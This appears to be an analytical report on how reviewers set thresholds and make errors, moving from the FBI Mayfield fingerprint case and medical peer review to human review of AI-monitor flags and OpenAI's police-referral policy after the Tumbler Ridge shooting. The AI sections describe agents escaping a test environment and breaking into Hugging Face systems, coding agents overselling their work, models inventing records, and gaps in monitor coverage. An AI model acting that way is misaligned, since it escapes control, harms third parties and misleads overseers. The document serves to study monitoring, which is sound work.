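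The examiners made the same mistake partly because a computer search had given them an exceptionally hard case. The FBI's database did not contain Daoud's prints, but the program searched an enormous number of others for the closest resemblance. Mayfield's print shared up to ten features with the one on the bag, so even an independent reviewer would have faced the same misleading similarity. The examiners then began to "find" further features in the blurred print that they had seen in Mayfield's clear one.

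The later reviewers also knew that a colleague had declared a match. The unit chief admitted that his high regard for the two examiners had biased him, and he had not done a full examination of his own. The verifier may have been more independent. He waited for Mayfield's original inked prints before deciding, and several colleagues said another examiner's opinion would not sway him. But he declined an interview and left no record of his reasoning.

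The Justice Department Office of the Inspector General did not find enough evidence to blame the verification procedure. It gave weight to the fact that the court's expert made the same mistake, although he had no FBI colleagues to contradict. But the court had asked him to review the FBI's identification, which weakens that argument because he knew the FBI's answer even though he was free of office pressure.

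The laboratory's general record is more worrying. The unit chief had not had to resolve any disputes between examiners and verifiers since taking the job in 2001, although his unit had made thousands of identifications. This could mean that examiners rarely made mistakes or that verifiers rarely caught them. The laboratory could find out which by including some known false matches in the verifiers' work.

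It is also unclear whether the seriousness of the crime contributed to the error. Several members of an international panel of fingerprint experts thought it had, but the Office of the Inspector General pointed out that the laboratory handled many high-profile cases without such errors. The same examiner had searched the database for seven other prints from the Madrid investigation, under the same pressure, without declaring a match.

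However, the office thought the laboratory's rules could lead an examiner to declare a false match in a terrorism case. An examiner who could neither identify nor exclude a suspect from a usable print would normally call the print "of no value". Investigators would then never hear that the suspect remained a possibility, so an examiner afraid of letting a terrorist go might declare a match instead. The office recommended allowing examiners to answer "inconclusive" in such cases, which would let them report a doubt without raising a false alarm. The laboratory resisted, partly because it feared giving juries an unsupported "maybe".

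The stakes probably mattered more after the identification. On 13 April, Spanish police reported that the prints did not match, but the laboratory repeated that it was certain before finding out why the Spanish police disagreed. By then the examiners had learned that Mayfield was a Muslim and had represented a convicted terrorist. The unit chief admitted that they might have caught the error if the suspect had been someone like the "Maytag Repairman", a harmless character from American advertising.

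### How many doctors have to agree

Medical reviewers disagree far more often than the FBI examiners did, which makes it easier to study the effect of combining their opinions. Forster, Taljaard and colleagues (2012), in *Reliability of the Peer-Review Process for Adverse Event Rating*, asked 30 doctors to review the same 319 reports of patients who had done badly after leaving hospital and decide whether medical care had caused each problem. One doctor blamed care in 7% of the cases and another in 68%. The doctors unanimously agreed that care was not to blame in seven cases, but they never unanimously blamed it. The median kappa between pairs of doctors was 0.26.

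Forster and colleagues had no independent record of which problems medical care had caused, so they inferred this with the same kind of statistical model that Kobewka and colleagues used for hospital deaths. They estimated that care had caused nearly half the problems. The average doctor detected 64% of the problems caused by care and raised false alarms on 17% of the rest.

On these figures, two doctors cannot establish with 95% certainty that care was to blame. Three doctors can if they all agree, five can if four of them agree, and 15 can if eight of them agree. *Combining ratings from multiple physician reviewers helped to overcome the uncertainty* (Forster, O'Rourke and Shojania, 2007) also found that a single reviewer tended to overestimate the likelihood of errors and that using several reviewers was more accurate.

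If doctors make unrelated mistakes, three doctors will all recognise a real case only 26% of the time. A majority vote of 15 doctors would detect 87% of real cases with a false alarm rate of about 0.1%, but few institutions can afford 15 reviewers per case.

The number of doctors needed also depends on the base rate. If care caused only 1% of the problems instead of nearly half, a unanimous verdict from three average doctors would be right only about 35% of the time. Reaching 95% certainty would require six doctors to agree, and all six would recognise a real case only about 7% of the time. A rule that works well when nearly half the cases are real failures could therefore miss almost all real failures in ordinary work, where they are rarer.

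These calculations probably make panels look more accurate than they are. Every doctor knew that the patient had a bad outcome, so hindsight bias could have pushed many of them in the same direction. The model would then treat their shared mistake as the truth, and a doctor who resisted the bias would appear inaccurate.

### When each reviewer relies on the others

Extra reviewers may also make one another less careful. After the September 2001 attacks, many experts called for more guards at American nuclear facilities. The political scientist Scott Sagan warned in *The Problem of Redundancy Problem* (2004) that this could make the facilities less secure, partly through "social shirking", in which each guard puts in less effort because others are on duty.

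*Thinking about How Many Guards Will Do the Job* (Bunn, 2004) examines the numbers behind this argument. In Sagan's example, a single guard is 75% effective, and each extra guard lowers every guard's effectiveness by 15 percentage points. Bunn thought it more plausible that each extra guard would lower effectiveness by a fixed proportion of its current level, such as 15% or 5%. The table shows, for each assumption, the chance that at least one guard stops an attack.

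| Guards | Each loses 15 points per addition | Each loses 15% per addition | Each loses 5% per addition |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| 2 | 84% | 87% | 92% |
| 3 | 83% | 90% | 97% |
| 4 | 76% | 92% | 98% |
| 5 | 56% | 92% | 99% |
| 6 | 0% | 91% | 99% |

Under Sagan's assumption, a third guard makes security slightly worse and six guards are useless. With a 5% loss, extra guards keep helping. Bunn noted that there were no public data on the size of the loss, and that having more guards could make them more effective. Some guards had said they would probably run from an attack because they felt hopelessly outnumbered.

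Bunn also pointed out that an institution that expands in a hurry may overwork its existing staff, hire less carefully and shorten training. Interviews with guards suggested that this was happening at some American nuclear plants. The problem applies equally to reviewers.

Shirking would be particularly damaging in the two-stage review that began this section, because a case counts as a failure only if both reviewers flag it. If each relied on the other and their individual detection rates fell from 90% to 80%, together they would miss 36 of the 100 real failures, compared with ten for a single careful reviewer.

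### Which procedures reduce which error

The table gives the likely effect of several remedies, compared with reviewers who work without them. The evidence behind them varies a great deal.

| Remedy | False alarms | Missed cases |
|---|---|---|
| Blind recheck of flagged cases | Fewer | Slightly more |
| Blind recheck of cleared cases | More | Fewer |
| Hidden known failures, with feedback | More | Fewer |
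| Ordinary cases mixed into the queue | Fewer | More |
| Pooled and recalibrated probabilities | Fewer | Fewer |
| Scoring reviewers on outcomes | Unknown | Unknown |

In a blind recheck, the second reviewer does not know the first one's verdict. The FBI Laboratory adopted blind rechecks after the Mayfield case for conclusions that rest on a single print. A supervisor chooses an examiner from a different team and provides unmarked photographs. The laboratory also sends some prints for recheck that the first examiner did not match to anyone, so that the second cannot assume there was a match. Examiners later said they could not guess the original verdict. Every examiner interviewed had been involved in at least a few disagreements, which had previously been extremely unusual.

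That is encouraging, but it does not show whether the disagreements corrected more errors than they caused. Researchers could settle this by giving examiners pairs of prints from known sources and telling half of them, chosen at random, what a previous examiner had concluded. Based on the earlier arithmetic, blindly rechecking only the flagged cases would probably mainly reduce false alarms. But an independent reviewer sometimes clears a real failure that one who deferred to the first reviewer would have confirmed.

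Hiding cases with known answers in a reviewer's queue, as Evans and colleagues did with mammograms, measures accuracy precisely only if there are enough of these cases. A reviewer who finds 18 of 20 hidden failures appears to have a detection rate of 90%, but the true rate could plausibly be anywhere from 68% to 99%. Estimating the rate to within five percentage points either way would take about 140 hidden failures.

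Planted cases can also change the threshold they are meant to measure. Epping and colleagues recommend two sets of cases, one that matches the real base rate for measuring accuracy and one with more real failures for giving feedback. Nobody has tested whether balanced feedback keeps working for months among professionals who see a real failure once in a thousand cases. A trial could randomly assign reviewers to balanced or realistic feedback and use a separate hidden set to count false alarms and missed cases.

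Mixing ordinary cases into a queue of flagged ones stops reviewers from treating a case's presence there as evidence that it is a real failure. After the Mayfield error, an internal FBI team proposed adding decoy prints to verifiers' work for this reason, but the laboratory found suitable decoys too difficult and time-consuming to prepare. Adding ordinary cases also lowers the share of real failures in the queue. In the opening example, 1,000 cleared cases would reduce that share from 15% to about 6%. The prevalence effect would then probably reduce false alarms and increase misses. Researchers still need a trial that gives reviewers the same flagged cases with different numbers of ordinary ones mixed in.

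Those 1,000 cleared cases would contain only about one real failure that the first reviewer missed. Randomly checking cleared cases is therefore a poor way to find missed failures, though a large enough sample can give a good estimate of how many the system misses.

### Judging reviewers by process or by outcome

An institution can also change what it holds reviewers accountable for. Researchers tested this between August 2014 and June 2015 in a forecasting tournament sponsored by a US intelligence research agency. They trained 1,850 people in good forecasting practice and had them estimate the chances of events such as a North Korean missile test. They randomly assigned participants to be judged on accuracy alone, on the quality of their forecasting process alone, or on both equally.

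The process score combined other forecasters' ratings of the participant's written reasoning with habits that had been associated with accuracy in previous years, such as updating forecasts often. The researchers measured accuracy with a squared-error score from 0 (perfect) to 2 (worst possible). The average forecast of those judged on outcomes scored 0.28, compared with 0.30 for those judged on both and 0.33 for those judged on process. The outcome group's lead over the process group grew during the tournament.

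Judging forecasters on process made their explanations more persuasive. Readers changed their own forecasts after 10.6% of the times they saw an explanation from this group, compared with 8.2% for the group judged on outcomes. About 85% of these changes improved accuracy for both groups' explanations. The difference in accuracy between individual forecasters in the two groups was small, so the results do not show that judging people on process makes them much worse at forecasting.

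The forecasting tournament is weak evidence that reviewers of rare failures should answer only for outcomes. The forecasters learned the results of about three questions a month, and nobody could dispute them. But a reviewer may wait years to learn about one missed failure, and hindsight bias can then distort how others judge the decision. The tournament's scores also did not separate false alarms from missed cases.

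An institution could give reviewers the frequent, undisputed results they normally lack by mixing cases with known answers into their work without identifying them. It could randomly assign reviewers to be held accountable for their accuracy on those cases, for the quality of their written reasoning, or for both, and then compare detection and false alarm rates on a second hidden set. It could also use the second set to compare informed rechecks with blind ones. To have an 80% chance of detecting a fall in the detection rate from 90% to 81%, as in the opening example, it would need about 240 known failures for each procedure. It would also need many known harmless cases, because a trial that planted only failures would favour the reviewers who raised the most alarms.

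## Which flagged AI outputs reach human reviewers, and how hard are they to judge?

A flagged output is an AI response, action or conversation that an automatic system has marked for closer review. AI companies handle too many conversations for people to read, so software scans them, estimates how serious each problem looks and passes a few to human reviewers. The reviewers' errors depend partly on which cases the software has filtered out.

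### From millions of sessions to a few human reviews

In March 2026, OpenAI described how it monitored its staff's coding agents, which are AI systems that write and run software with little supervision. Another AI model checked tens of millions of the agents' sessions. About 1,000 went to people for review, and none was at the highest severity level. OpenAI had no reliable measure of how many problems the monitor had missed.

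If there were 20 million sessions, people reviewed one in 20,000. That is few enough for them to examine each one carefully and find out how many of the monitor's alarms were false, but they learn nothing about real failures in the other sessions. Under 0.1% of traffic also ran outside the monitoring. That could be up to 20,000 sessions in every 20 million that neither software nor people checked.

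OpenAI's *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (October 2026) describes a larger system with four automatic layers. The layer that needs the least computing power consists of activation probes, small programs that look for worrying patterns in a model's internal activity, according to NDTV Profit's *OpenAI Reveals How It Plans To Stop AI Agents From Taking Unauthorised*. OpenAI sets these to catch as much as possible and accepts some false alarms. An AI reviewer then reads the agent's recent conversation, reasoning and tool use. If something looks suspicious, an investigative agent reconstructs what happened and can run code to check the evidence. For sensitive work, a final automatic layer compares the transcript with network records before deciding whether to alert a person, according to Diario TI's *OpenAI* (2026).

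Like extra stages of human review, these layers miss some real failures. OpenAI checks what the probes miss by sending the AI reviewer a random 5% of the activity they clear. This sample cannot show what the AI reviewer misses in internal coding sessions, because those sessions skip the probes and go straight to the reviewer. Diario TI reports that the company is still testing whether the probes can detect unfamiliar kinds of misbehaviour. OpenAI's listed checks also include audits of current internal traffic and tests on recorded incidents and simulated attacks.

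In a serious failure in July 2026, OpenAI's agents escaped from an isolated test environment and broke into systems belonging to Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. The incident started during internal security tests in which OpenAI was not running its misbehaviour monitors, so there was no flag to review.

OpenAI later replayed the recorded behaviour with its current monitors. According to Diario TI, the monitors alerted the security team about 30 minutes after the escape, more than 30 hours before the real agents had broken into Hugging Face. This suggests that wider coverage would have helped. But OpenAI had strengthened the system in response to this incident, so the replay is weak evidence of how well it would detect a new kind of failure. Better evidence comes from a live case in September, when the monitors detected another escape within 15 minutes and a person began reviewing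 it three minutes later.

OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk* (2026) reports that by November the company was monitoring its most advanced models in most internal and external settings, including all internal uses that involve tools. This should reduce the number of failures that go unscanned, but monitors can still wrongly clear failures they do scan.

### Deciding which cases are serious

The number of cases human reviewers see also depends on what the software counts as serious. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* used an AI judge to read 8,600 real coding sessions. Among other problems, the judge looked for overselling, in which an agent tells the user its work is more complete or better tested than it is. A case counted as severe if the behaviour was flagrant or had major consequences, such as an untested change going live.

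The judge marked a case as a "tough call" if the arguments on each side were about equally strong, so that repeated judgements would split about evenly. A second AI model then argued as strongly as it could that each severe flag was wrong and decided whether to overturn it. This step suits the researchers' particular aim of avoiding false alarms in severe cases, but it cannot recover any severe case that the judge cleared.

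They found severe overselling in 1.8% of sessions in a public dataset. At that rate, 20 million sessions would contain 360,000 cases, compared with the roughly 1,000 that OpenAI sent to human reviewers. The two figures do not conflict, because they cover different users, models and kinds of misbehaviour. But they show that the number of cases sent to human reviewers is a poor measure of how often agents misbehave.

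An institution might sensibly send only the hard cases to human reviewers and leave the rest to software, but this selection would make even excellent reviewers look unreliable.

In *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, Sheahan (2026) had OpenAI models score problems in conversations from 0 (none) to 7 (most severe). GPT-5's scores were closer to human experts' labels than those of the older models o3 and o1, and GPT-5 found more of the real problems. The test contained a higher share of problems than ordinary traffic does, so GPT-5 would find fewer problems per conversation in everyday use.

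### What a clean sample can rule out

Suppose that software clears 20 million sessions, and people check 1,000 of them at random and find nothing wrong. If a share p of the cleared sessions were bad, the chance of drawing 1,000 good ones in a row would be:

(1 − p)¹⁰⁰⁰

The chance of a clean result falls to 5% when about 0.3% of the sessions are bad. Up to 0.3% of the sessions, or 60,000, could therefore be bad without making the clean result very surprising. Statisticians quickly estimate this limit with the rule of three, which divides 3 by the number of cases checked.

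| Cleared sessions checked, none bad | Highest plausible share | Highest plausible number in 20 million |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 0.3% | 60,000 |
| 10,000 | 0.03% | 6,000 |
| 100,000 | 0.003% | 600 |
| 1,000,000 | 0.0003% | 60 |

The table assumes that reviewers recognise every bad session they read. If they caught only 70%, as the radiologists did with the cancers planted in routine screening, checking 1,000 sessions would be equivalent to checking 700 perfectly, and up to about 86,000 sessions could be bad.

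A 5% sample of 20 million sessions is a million sessions, which would put OpenAI in the bottom row if the sample turned out clean. But an AI model reads that sample, and if the model never recognises a certain kind of failure, even a million clean results don't show how common that failure is.

The same arithmetic applies to the statement in OpenAI's March account that the monitor had flagged everything employees reported independently. If there were 30 such reports, the monitor could still be missing up to 10% of the problems employees notice, and many more of the problems they don't notice.

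### Harder cases after a stricter screen

In face recognition, researchers have directly measured how automated screening affects the people who check its results. The software scores how alike two faces are and reports a match when the score is above a chosen threshold. Raising the threshold reduces false matches, in which two different people are reported as the same person. These are the software's false alarms, and the reviewer's job is to catch them.

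Edakoth and colleagues tested 801 volunteers on pairs of photographs selected with four commercial algorithms. Each volunteer judged 12 pairs, all selected with the same algorithm. In three pairs, both photographs showed the same person. The other nine pairs showed different people whom the software could confuse, with three pairs at each of three security levels.

| Security level | Share of different-person pairs the software wrongly matches | False matches that volunteers caught | d′ |
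|---|---|---|---|
| Lower | 1 in 1,000 to 1 in 10,000 | 91.5% | 1.81 |
| Medium | 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 100,000 | about 90% | 1.70 |
| Higher | 1 in 100,000 to 1 in 1 million | 79% | 1.24 |

The volunteers accepted more than twice as many false matches at the higher security level as at the lower one. They saw the pairs in random order and did not know the security levels, so they could hardly have changed their threshold to suit each one. Edakoth and colleagues nevertheless describe them as also using a less cautious threshold at the higher level, because c fell from 0.46 to 0.18.

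A simpler explanation is that the midpoint from which c is measured moved. As the different people looked more alike, the bell curve for pairs of different people shifted towards the curve for pairs of the same person. c fell by half as much as d′, as it would if the volunteers' threshold had not changed. The harder cases the software gave them are enough to explain the extra errors.

A stricter setting still leaves fewer errors in total. Suppose the software compares 10 million pairs of different people. If it wrongly matches 1 pair in 1,000, it produces 10,000 false matches, and at the measured rates people would accept about 880 of them. If it wrongly matches 1 in 100,000, it produces 100 false matches, and people would accept about 21. An institution that loosened the setting to give its reviewers easier cases would improve their success rate but have about 40 times as many errors.

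Reviewers can also reject correct results. The volunteers accepted only 67% of the pairs that did show the same person, counting "not sure" as a rejection. If these pairs had been matches to a list of dangerous people, the review would have turned about a third of the correct alarms into missed cases.

The choice of algorithm also affected how well the volunteers judged the pairs. At the higher level, their d′ was 1.06 for one algorithm's pairs and 1.44 for another's, although the algorithms were about equally accurate. A company choosing between two monitors could therefore compare how well people judge each one's flags, as well as how many flags are false.

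The volunteers were untrained, and Edakoth and colleagues chose the most similar pairs at each level and the least similar pairs that the software still matched correctly. Trained reviewers working on a typical mix of pairs should do better on both. But other features of the test probably made it easier than real work. The photographs were of high quality, and nobody told the volunteers that the software had declared a match. Three-quarters of the pairs were false matches. In many real queues most matches are genuine, so the prevalence effect could make reviewers there overlook more of the false ones.

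### When a second look changes the label

People who recheck AI flags often overturn them. *Characterizing Delusional Spirals through Human-LLM Chat Logs* (2026) used an AI model to label messages from chatbot conversations. Because the subject is sensitive, two of the researchers reread every user message the model had labelled as showing suicidal or violent thoughts. They confirmed 69 of the 81 suicidal labels (85%) and 82 of the 133 violent ones (62%).

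If the researchers were right, the 63 labels they rejected were false alarms. But they reread in full only what the model had flagged, so this step could lower the counts but not raise them. A category that people check this way will look rarer than an equally common one they leave to the model.

Human reviewers can also be wrong. *Log analysis is necessary for credible evaluation of AI agents* (2026) compares several attempts to find faulty tasks among 50 tasks from a test of AI agents for airline customer service. The researchers judged 25 tasks faulty by hand. GPT-5 flagged 35 tasks, including 23 of those 25, and Claude Sonnet 4.5 flagged 33, including 24 of the 25.

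If the researchers were always right, GPT-5 raised 12 false alarms and Sonnet raised nine. But both models flagged 29 of the same tasks as faulty, so the researchers must have passed at least six of those. The two models could have made the same mistakes, but these tasks are the obvious ones to recheck before counting them as false alarms.

Selvam and Ghosh (2026) found in *Eval-Pair Matrix* that nearly all apparent false alarms can turn out, on close inspection, not to be false alarms. They had an AI model change one fact in the source passages for a set of questions. Three models answered the questions from the altered passages, and the same three then judged each answer against the original passages without knowing which fact had changed.

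An automatic label recorded whether each answer repeated the planted error. If a judge flagged an answer labeled as not repeating it, the flag counted as a false alarm. This happened in 209 of 1,087 verdicts (19%).

A person then reviewed 25 of those apparent false alarms and confirmed none of them as false alarms. In 22, the answer contained some other real error. For example, one answer about American accounting rules avoided the planted error but credited a rule change to the wrong organisation. Of the other three cases, the automatic label was wrong in two and one was unclear.

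The judges looked for any error, while the label recorded only one, so the 19% mostly measured this difference in definitions. By the rule of three, up to about 12% of such flags could still be false alarms. The sample was also targeted instead of random, and only one person reviewed it. The same review confirmed only six of nine apparent misses.

Reviewers may also agree with a flag just because someone showed it to them. *One note in three* (2026) examines errors in medical notes written by three AI systems. Human reviewers checked 33 of the 618 errors that AI flagged and upheld 32. This could mean that the flags were very accurate or that the reviewers agreed too readily.

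The work also cites a study in which clinicians without AI help found errors in 6.2% of AI-written notes, while an automatic reviewer flagged errors in 24.4% of the same notes. Either the clinicians missed most of the errors, or the software raised many false alarms. As with the FBI's fingerprint verifiers, planting some known false flags would show how readily reviewers agree with a flag.

### Some kinds of flag are much less reliable

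A single false alarm rate can hide large differences between kinds of flag. In *Auditing AI peer reviewers*, Zubeldia, Bolliet and colleagues (2026) planted 357 errors in copies of 30 recent astrophysics and machine learning papers. They gave these copies to 12 AI reviewing systems, along with a copy of each paper that contained no planted errors.

The false alarm rate was the share of flags on the clean copies that were clearly wrong. It was below 10% for most systems. Across the leading systems, 3% of flags about general issues, such as a contradiction between a paper's methods and its results, were false. For flags about mathematics, the rate was 30% in astrophysics and 67% in machine learning. Mathematics accounted for half of all false alarms.

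If these figures hold elsewhere, a journal editor could give general flags a quick check and send mathematical ones to a specialist. Spreading reviewers' time evenly over all flags would give the least reliable ones too little attention.

The share of flags that are false can also make the better of two systems look worse. With longer, more detailed instructions, GPT-5.5 found 81% of the planted errors instead of 64%, and raised nine false alarms on the machine learning papers instead of 12. But its total number of flags fell from 131 to 69, so the false share rose from 9% to 13%.

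These samples are small, and AI models and other software made nearly all the judgements about which flags were false. A module from the researchers' own reviewing system checked the mathematics flags. People checked the results for only one paper, and only for detection. Given what Selvam and Ghosh found, the 67% in particular needs to be rechecked by people.

Some errors are hard for both software and people to judge. *PremiseCheck* (Song, Yan and colleagues, 2026) examined whether comments in peer reviews were factually correct about the reviewed paper. Only 4.8% of comments on language-processing papers and 2.5% of those on natural science papers contained a factual error.

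GPT-5.5 read each paper and estimated how likely each comment was to be correct. When one comment was wrong and another correct, it gave the wrong one the lower estimate 63% to 68% of the time, depending on the field, compared with 50% for guessing. If the estimates for correct and wrong comments follow two equally wide bell curves, this corresponds to a d′ of about 0.5 to 0.65, below the 0.8 for eyewitness identification of faces. To catch half of the wrong comments in the natural science reviews, a checker with this accuracy would have to flag about a quarter of the correct ones, and fewer than 5% of the comments it flagged would be wrong.

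Two of the researchers also classified 178 comments that experts had already called incorrect as mistakes of fact or mistakes of opinion, and their agreement had a kappa of 0.70. Doctors usually agree less than this about whether deaths were preventable, but the researchers had a much narrower question to answer.

### Finding failures that nothing flagged

Random checks of cleared cases find few failures, so Sheahan looked where failures are more likely. AI models searched past ChatGPT conversations for signs that the user's mood had worsened, then assessed whether ChatGPT could have caused the change. These conversations were about twice as likely to break OpenAI's published rules for how its models should behave.

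In one example, a user asked ChatGPT for a spreadsheet program to delete certain data. The request was ambiguous, and ChatGPT's code deleted entire rows. The mistake became obvious only when the user complained of losing all their data. A monitor reading the answer before the user ran the code could easily have approved it.

Reviewing conversations in which users become unhappy is a good way to find failures, but it gives a poor estimate of how many there are. Suppose that users become unhappy in 1 million of 20 million cleared conversations. Reviewers check 5,000 conversations with unhappy users and 5,000 of the rest, and find 10 failures in the first group and five in the second.

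| | Conversations | Failures found in 5,000 | Estimated failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| User's mood worsened | 1 million | 10 | 2,000 |
| No sign of this | 19 million | 5 | 19,000 |
| Total | 20 million | | 21,000 |

The correct method scales each group up separately and gives an estimate of 21,000 failures. Dividing the 15 failures by the 10,000 conversations and applying that rate to all 20 million would give 30,000. Failures are twice as common among unhappy users, but about 90% of them are in conversations where nobody seemed upset. Both estimates are very rough because so few failures were found, but a company that checked only conversations where users seemed dissatisfied would miss most failures.

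It would be especially likely to miss failures that please the user, such as flattery or a convincing false answer. The person harmed may not be in the conversation. Sheahan describes a user who asked for help making someone cry and got step-by-step advice. The case was discovered because the user became anxious, but a contented user could have received the same advice without anyone noticing.

Some failures may be too rare to appear in any practical sample of ordinary conversations. OpenAI's *How we measure alignment*, published in December 2026, describes auditor agents, which try many variations of a task to find conditions under which a model misbehaves. For example, these agents have caught models inventing replacement records without telling the user. Because the agents search specifically for misbehavior, their results show that a failure is possible but not how often it happens.

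The company also removes identifying details from a set of real conversations and has different models continue them. Every model gets the same conversations, so none can look worse simply because it received harder requests. But a model may notice that the situation is artificial and behave differently, and a fixed set of conversations may contain no examples of a very rare failure.

Seeing a user's angry reply could also cause hindsight bias in reviewers judging the answer that provoked it. The two-stage method suggested for hospital deaths would work here too, with reviewers recording one verdict before they see the user's reaction and another afterwards. They need the second verdict because the reaction can contain real evidence, as it did with the deleted spreadsheet. Comparing the two verdicts would show how often the reaction revealed a failure reviewers had missed and how often it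 led them to criticise a reasonable answer.

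## How do reviewers of AI conversations change their threshold after serious harm?

Over several days in June 2025, a ChatGPT user described scenes of gun violence. OpenAI's software flagged the account, and about a dozen employees discussed it. Some took the descriptions as a warning of real violence and urged senior managers to contact the Canadian police, according to The Decoder's *OpenAI staff debated alerting Canadian police about violent ChatGPT logs*. The managers banned the account but did not report it. On 10 February 2026 the user, an 18-year-old, killed eight people in Tumbler Ridge, British Columbia. The victims were her mother, her 11-year-old brother, and five students and an educator at the local secondary school.

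This was a missed case, because reviewers examined a real danger and judged it not serious enough to report. It is less clear whether they judged badly given the evidence they had.

### The standard in June 2025

At the time, OpenAI reported users to the police only if their activity indicated "an imminent and credible risk of serious physical harm to others". The company decided that this account did not meet that standard. CityNews' *Tumbler Ridge shooter’s ChatGPT account banned in 2025 for references to violence* (2026) also gives OpenAI's reasons for not reporting people too readily. Unannounced police visits can distress the account holder, and reports raise privacy concerns.

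Mint, citing a Wall Street Journal investigation, describes a wider dispute inside the company. In the summer of 2025, staff from several departments met to discuss about ten cases and agree on criteria for reporting. The investigators wanted to report far more cases than the 15 to 30 the company typically referred each year. The legal team argued for more privacy, reportedly echoing the chief executive, Sam Altman.

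Such a dispute can be about how likely a user is to attack someone, or about how bad a needless police visit is compared with a missed attack. The rule for the best threshold keeps the two apart. It needs one addition here, because the police may fail to prevent an attack they know about. If p is the chance that the user will attack and s is the chance that a report would prevent it, reporting is worthwhile when:

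p × s × harm of an attack > (1 − p) × harm of a needless police visit

If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit and a report would always prevent the attack, the company should report anyone whose chance of attacking is above about 0.1%. If a report would prevent only one attack in ten, the cut-off rises to about 1%. The one-in-ten figure may be closer to the truth in this case, since the shooter already had a history of mental health contacts with the police, according to The Independent's *ChatGPT-maker OpenAI considered alerting Canadian police about school shooting suspect months ago*.

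Both cut-offs are far below what most people would mean by a credible and imminent risk, which supports the staff who wanted to report. But very few people who describe violence to a chatbot go on to attack anyone. If 1 in 10,000 flagged users did, and messages like these were 20 times as common among future attackers as among other flagged users, this user's chance of attacking someone would have been about 0.2%, which is above the first cut-off and below the second. The right decision depended on quantities that nobody at the company could have known with any precision.

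The word "imminent" caused a separate problem. The attack came more than seven months after the ban, so a reviewer who had correctly predicted it could still have decided it did not meet the standard.

### Judging the decision afterwards

OpenAI's staff also debated the case of a teenager in Texas who had ChatGPT role-play a shooting at his school and uploaded photographs of himself with a gun and a map of the building. Mint reports that the company's leaders decided not to contact the authorities about him either, and that employees know of no violence by him since. From these descriptions, the evidence against him seems at least as alarming as the evidence in the Canadian case. But people who know how both cases turned out will tend to see the Canadian decision as a terrible mistake and the Texas decision as reasonable, just as the doctors judged the same care more harshly after a death.

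Outsiders cannot check what the reviewers saw in June 2025. OpenAI has refused to give the provincial government the shooter's chat history (Weichel, 2026, *OpenAI refused to share Tumbler Ridge shooter’s chat history*), and the province sued the company in California in September. Mark Follman, a journalist at *Mother Jones*, has read large parts of the history and calls it "far more extensive and disturbing" than the public knew. But he was describing chats from two accounts, and the reviewers who debated the case in June had only the first.

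OpenAI discovered the second account after the police had named the shooter. *Ottawa says Tumbler Ridge ChatGPT report raises ‘serious questions’ about OpenAI* (Vennavally-Rao, 2026) reports that Follman asked whether the company's systems had ever flagged the account and got no answer. A lower threshold for human reviewers might have led them to call the police if they saw the account and cleared it, but would have made no difference if the software never flagged it.

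### Looser criteria

On 26 February 2026, OpenAI's vice-president of global policy wrote to Canadian ministers that the company had refined its criteria "several months ago" with help from mental health, behavioural and law enforcement experts (O'Leary, 2026). Reviewers no longer needed a user to discuss the target, means and timing of an attack before they could find a risk of imminent violence. She wrote that under these criteria the company would report the account it had banned in June 2025.

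These criteria lower the threshold for a report. The claim about the banned account is less informative because everyone who made it knew about the shooting. A fair test would disguise the account, mix it with similar accounts whose owners are not known to have harmed anyone, and give them all to reviewers who do not know the case. Canada's AI Safety Institute would be well placed to run this test. According to Narcity's *AI safety institute looking at OpenAI protocols* (2026), it had access to all of OpenAI's protocols by April 2026 and was working on a report.

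It is unclear whether the shooting caused the change. Global News' *OpenAI says Tumbler Ridge shooter would be flagged to police today* reports that the company did not say exactly when it changed the criteria. If it did so before 10 February, the original change cannot have been a reaction to the deaths. The meeting in the summer of 2025 suggests that staff were already pressing for a change.

The pressure afterwards could still have lowered the threshold further. O'Leary promised to keep revising the criteria in light of the case and to reassess the thresholds of the automatic detection systems. *Ottawa demands OpenAI revisit ChatGPT messages flagged for safety reasons* (Osman, 2026) reports that in March Canada's AI minister, Evan Solomon, asked the company to review every message it had flagged in the past year and reconsider whether to refer it to the police. The second reviewers would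 know about Tumbler Ridge and would see only the messages the software had already flagged.

OpenAI's *Our commitment to community safety* (April 2026) describes the resulting process. Trained reviewers read each flagged conversation in context and can dismiss it, ban the user or escalate the case. A small number of escalated cases are investigated further using structured criteria, and mental health and behavioural experts help with the difficult ones. The company still reports only risks it considers imminent and credible, but reviewers have more freedom to infer them.

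### From 30 referrals a year to 200 in three months

OpenAI made more than 200 referrals to law enforcement between July and September 2026, as Rijo (2026), in *OpenAI made over 200 law enforcement referrals in Q3 2026*, reports. At that rate it would make at least 800 a year. Compared with the earlier 15 to 30, that is an increase of:

800 / 30 ≈ 27 times, to 800 / 15 ≈ 53 times

Care applications in England rose by only 34% in the year after the Baby P publicity, although social workers were already making thousands of them.

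User growth cannot explain much of the 27-fold increase. OpenAI estimated in 2025 that 0.15% of its weekly users, about 1.2 million people, showed signs of suicidal planning or intent, which implies about 800 million weekly users. 27 times as many users would be more than 21 billion people, well over twice the world's population.

Better detection could explain more of the rise in referrals. The company has worked on recognising warning signs that build up over a long conversation or across several, so its software may now pass reviewers many dangerous cases it used to miss. If the number of users had grown by a quarter and the software found twice as many reportable cases per user, referrals would be 2.5 times as high without any change in how reviewers judged cases. To reach the actual figure, the share of cases that reviewers report would still have to be 11 to 21 times as large as before.

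The two figures may also count different things. The earlier range comes from people who spoke to The Wall Street Journal, and the later figure comes from OpenAI. A user whom OpenAI reported to two agencies might count once in the first and twice in the second. Double counting alone could not produce a 27-fold increase, but a broader definition of a referral might account for much of it.

A lower threshold probably explains much of the rise in referrals. It is much less certain that the Tumbler Ridge shooting lowered it, because the company has published no comparable figures for the quarters in between. If referrals had already climbed steeply by December 2025, the earlier change in criteria would be the more likely cause. If they jumped after February, the shooting and the political reaction would be more likely.

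### The case for and against more false alarms

Kevin Leyton-Brown, a computer scientist at the University of British Columbia, expects the stricter policy to flag more people wrongly. In CityNews' *Expert warns of incorrect flagging amid OpenAI standard review* (2026), he compares it to automatic searches for child abuse images, which flagged parents who had photographed their child in the bath, and to no-fly lists that innocent people struggled to get off. He accepts that society may regulate such monitoring, but says any such system will produce false positives.

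The argument for accepting needless visits is that a missed attack is much worse. If an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a needless visit, and reporting a future attacker prevents the attack one time in ten, the company could justify up to 100 needless visits for every future attacker it reports. David Eby, the premier of British Columbia, objects to companies choosing their own threshold when they face no apparent consequences for getting it wrong, and he wants a national minimum standard for reporting.

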